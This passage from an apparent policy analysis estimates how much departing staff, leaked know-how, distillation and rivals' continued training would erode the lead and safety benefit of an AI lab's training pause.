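The evidence on how long a rival takes to use a method is only indirect. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later without access to OpenAI's staff or code. Meta released its first new model nine months after its hiring round, but it was rebuilding its whole AI effort. A frontier lab can test a simple suggestion on a small model much sooner. A rival would gain 6 to 10 days if it used the know-how after two weeks, and 2 to 4 days if it took nine months, which could include six months of garden leave.

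How long a secret stays valuable is almost as uncertain. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. At that rate, the gap halves about every six months, which happens to match the starting value for a secret's half-life. But extra chips, published papers or copying could have narrowed the gap, as could secrets losing their value. If AI has sped up since the summer of 2026, as Amodei says, secrets may now lose half their value in three months, and the gain would fall to 3 to 5 days. For tacit knowledge with a half-life of four years, the gain would be 6 to 10 days.

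Most of these changes alter the rival's gain by a few days each, but their effects can combine. Suppose 2 percent of staff know each secret. Ten extra leavers would give the rival less than a day if know-how accounted for only six weeks of the lead, the rival could use a quarter of it, and secrets lost half their value every three months. They would give it about three weeks if the lead were six months, the rival could use four-fifths of the know-how within a month, and secrets lasted twice as long as in the starting case. Under the same assumptions, 100 extra leavers would give it more than three months. The number of extra leavers therefore matters most, but it is also the input with the least evidence.

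### What the formula leaves out

The hiring lab also gains the leavers' labour. If it has 1,000 researchers, ten more increase its research staff by 1 percent. Even if progress rose in proportion, which is unlikely when chips are scarce, this would save it less than four days a year. A hundred recruits could save it up to 36 days a year, more than the 23 days their secrets would save, and the labour saving would recur for as long as they stayed. The pausing lab would lose the same labour, though the loss might matter less during the pause than afterwards, when the lab had to start a large training run without them.

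A whole team is not a random sample of staff either. Ten people from one post-training group know many of the same things, so together they know fewer secrets than ten people from different groups, and the formula overstates how much they know. But they may know one part of the training recipe completely and can use it together immediately, so the formula also understates how much of their knowledge the rival can use.

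If one departing engineer took a written copy of every secret, the number of other leavers would hardly matter. Competitors would get all the closely held secrets that the usual leavers had missed. With the starting values, that would give them a gain of about 26 days, slightly more than they would get from 100 honest leavers. A lab about to announce a pause might therefore protect itself better by checking file transfers that week than by persuading a few more people to stay.

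The formula also treats the rival as a follower that can only close a gap, but in practice each lab knows some things the other doesn't. A rival that combined the pausing lab's post-training methods with its own better data might overtake that lab, and even a rival that was already ahead could learn something useful.

### Training on, and other ways to catch up

If a lab stopped all its research for six weeks, a rival that kept working would close the gap between them by 42 days, six to nine times the 5 to 7 days it would gain from ten extra departures. Each additional month of the pause would close the gap by another month, whereas with the starting values, the rival could gain at most 32 days from leaks, even if it learned every secret.

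The comparison is less favorable for Anthropic's actual delay. If its next model comes out six weeks late, competitors gain up to 42 days in the market, but the AI Futures model estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. If ten extra researchers joined one rival because of the delay, they could speed that rival up by more than the delay slowed the field. But a delay this mild gives few people a reason to leave, especially when many of them wanted a slowdown.

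Leaked know-how can bring a rival's next model forward, whereas the rival's continued training during a pause does not, because it would have trained that model anyway. In a hypothetical case, the pausing lab would have reached some dangerous ability on day 100 and its rival on day 190. A complete six-week halt would move the lab to day 142, and a leak worth 7 days would move the rival to day 183. The ability would still first appear 42 days later than it otherwise would have.

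Now suppose the rival had been due to reach the ability on day 110. Without a leak, the pause would delay the ability's first appearance by 10 days. With a leak, the rival gets there on day 103, and the delay is 3 days. A small leak can therefore cancel most of the delay from a pause when two labs are nearly level. If they were exactly level, the ability would appear a week earlier than without the pause.

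The rival may slow down too. In July 2026 Sam Altman said a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills in November that new safety requirements could slow its releases. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post believed safety problems had already delayed OpenAI that autumn by about as long as Anthropic would be delayed, in which case neither company gained much on the other.

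Published research can give a rival far more than a few departing staff can. DeepSeek's R1 paper was worth nearly 7 points on Epoch AI's scale to a company without a reasoning model. The leading American labs were gaining about one point a month, so the paper offered such a company roughly half a year of progress. A gain of 7 days is about a quarter of a point, too little for any public test to detect. Few papers matter as much, though, and labs now publish less.

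The half-life in the formula already accounts for independent discovery, since a secret loses value as others discover it themselves or read about it. Adding these discoveries to the leak as a separate gain would count them twice.

A competitor can also collect answers from a lab's released models and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. This requires no former employees and transfers some of what the lab achieved, but not its methods. The commenter who thought OpenAI had slowed down also believed that Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies had begun to fall behind as a result, though this is one person's reading. A pause also limits distillation, because competitors can't collect answers from a model that nobody has trained yet. A six-week delay keeps the next model's answers from them for about six more weeks, which could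 offset some of the know-how that departing employees take.

### Secrets during a long pause

Amodei still describes American systems as 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the gap had kept halving every six months since early 2025, it would now be almost too small to measure. The most likely explanation is that the leading labs make new discoveries about as fast as competitors catch up with the old ones. A pause would interrupt the discoveries that maintain the lead.

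With the six-month half-life, someone who left a lab a year after it stopped all its research would bring a competitor a quarter as much useful know-how as someone who left on the first day. Most people who object to a pause will probably leave early, when their know-how would be most useful to a competitor.

Anthropic's secrets will lose value more slowly than if it had stopped all research, because its other research continues. If discoveries continued at half the usual rate, its stock of secrets would be worth 75 percent of its starting value after six months, instead of 50 percent. It would mainly lack knowledge that comes only from training at full scale, such as whether a method that helps a small model also helps a very large one. The staff it moved will develop methods for alignment and security. Anthropic has less reason to guard some of these, since Amodei wants other companies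 to adopt its safety techniques, and a researcher who took them to a competitor might make that company's models safer.

The lead would shrink during a complete halt. A rival three months behind that kept working would catch up after three months, and *L* would be zero from then on. Anyone who left after that could no longer help the rival catch up, but could still tell it about methods it had never tried.
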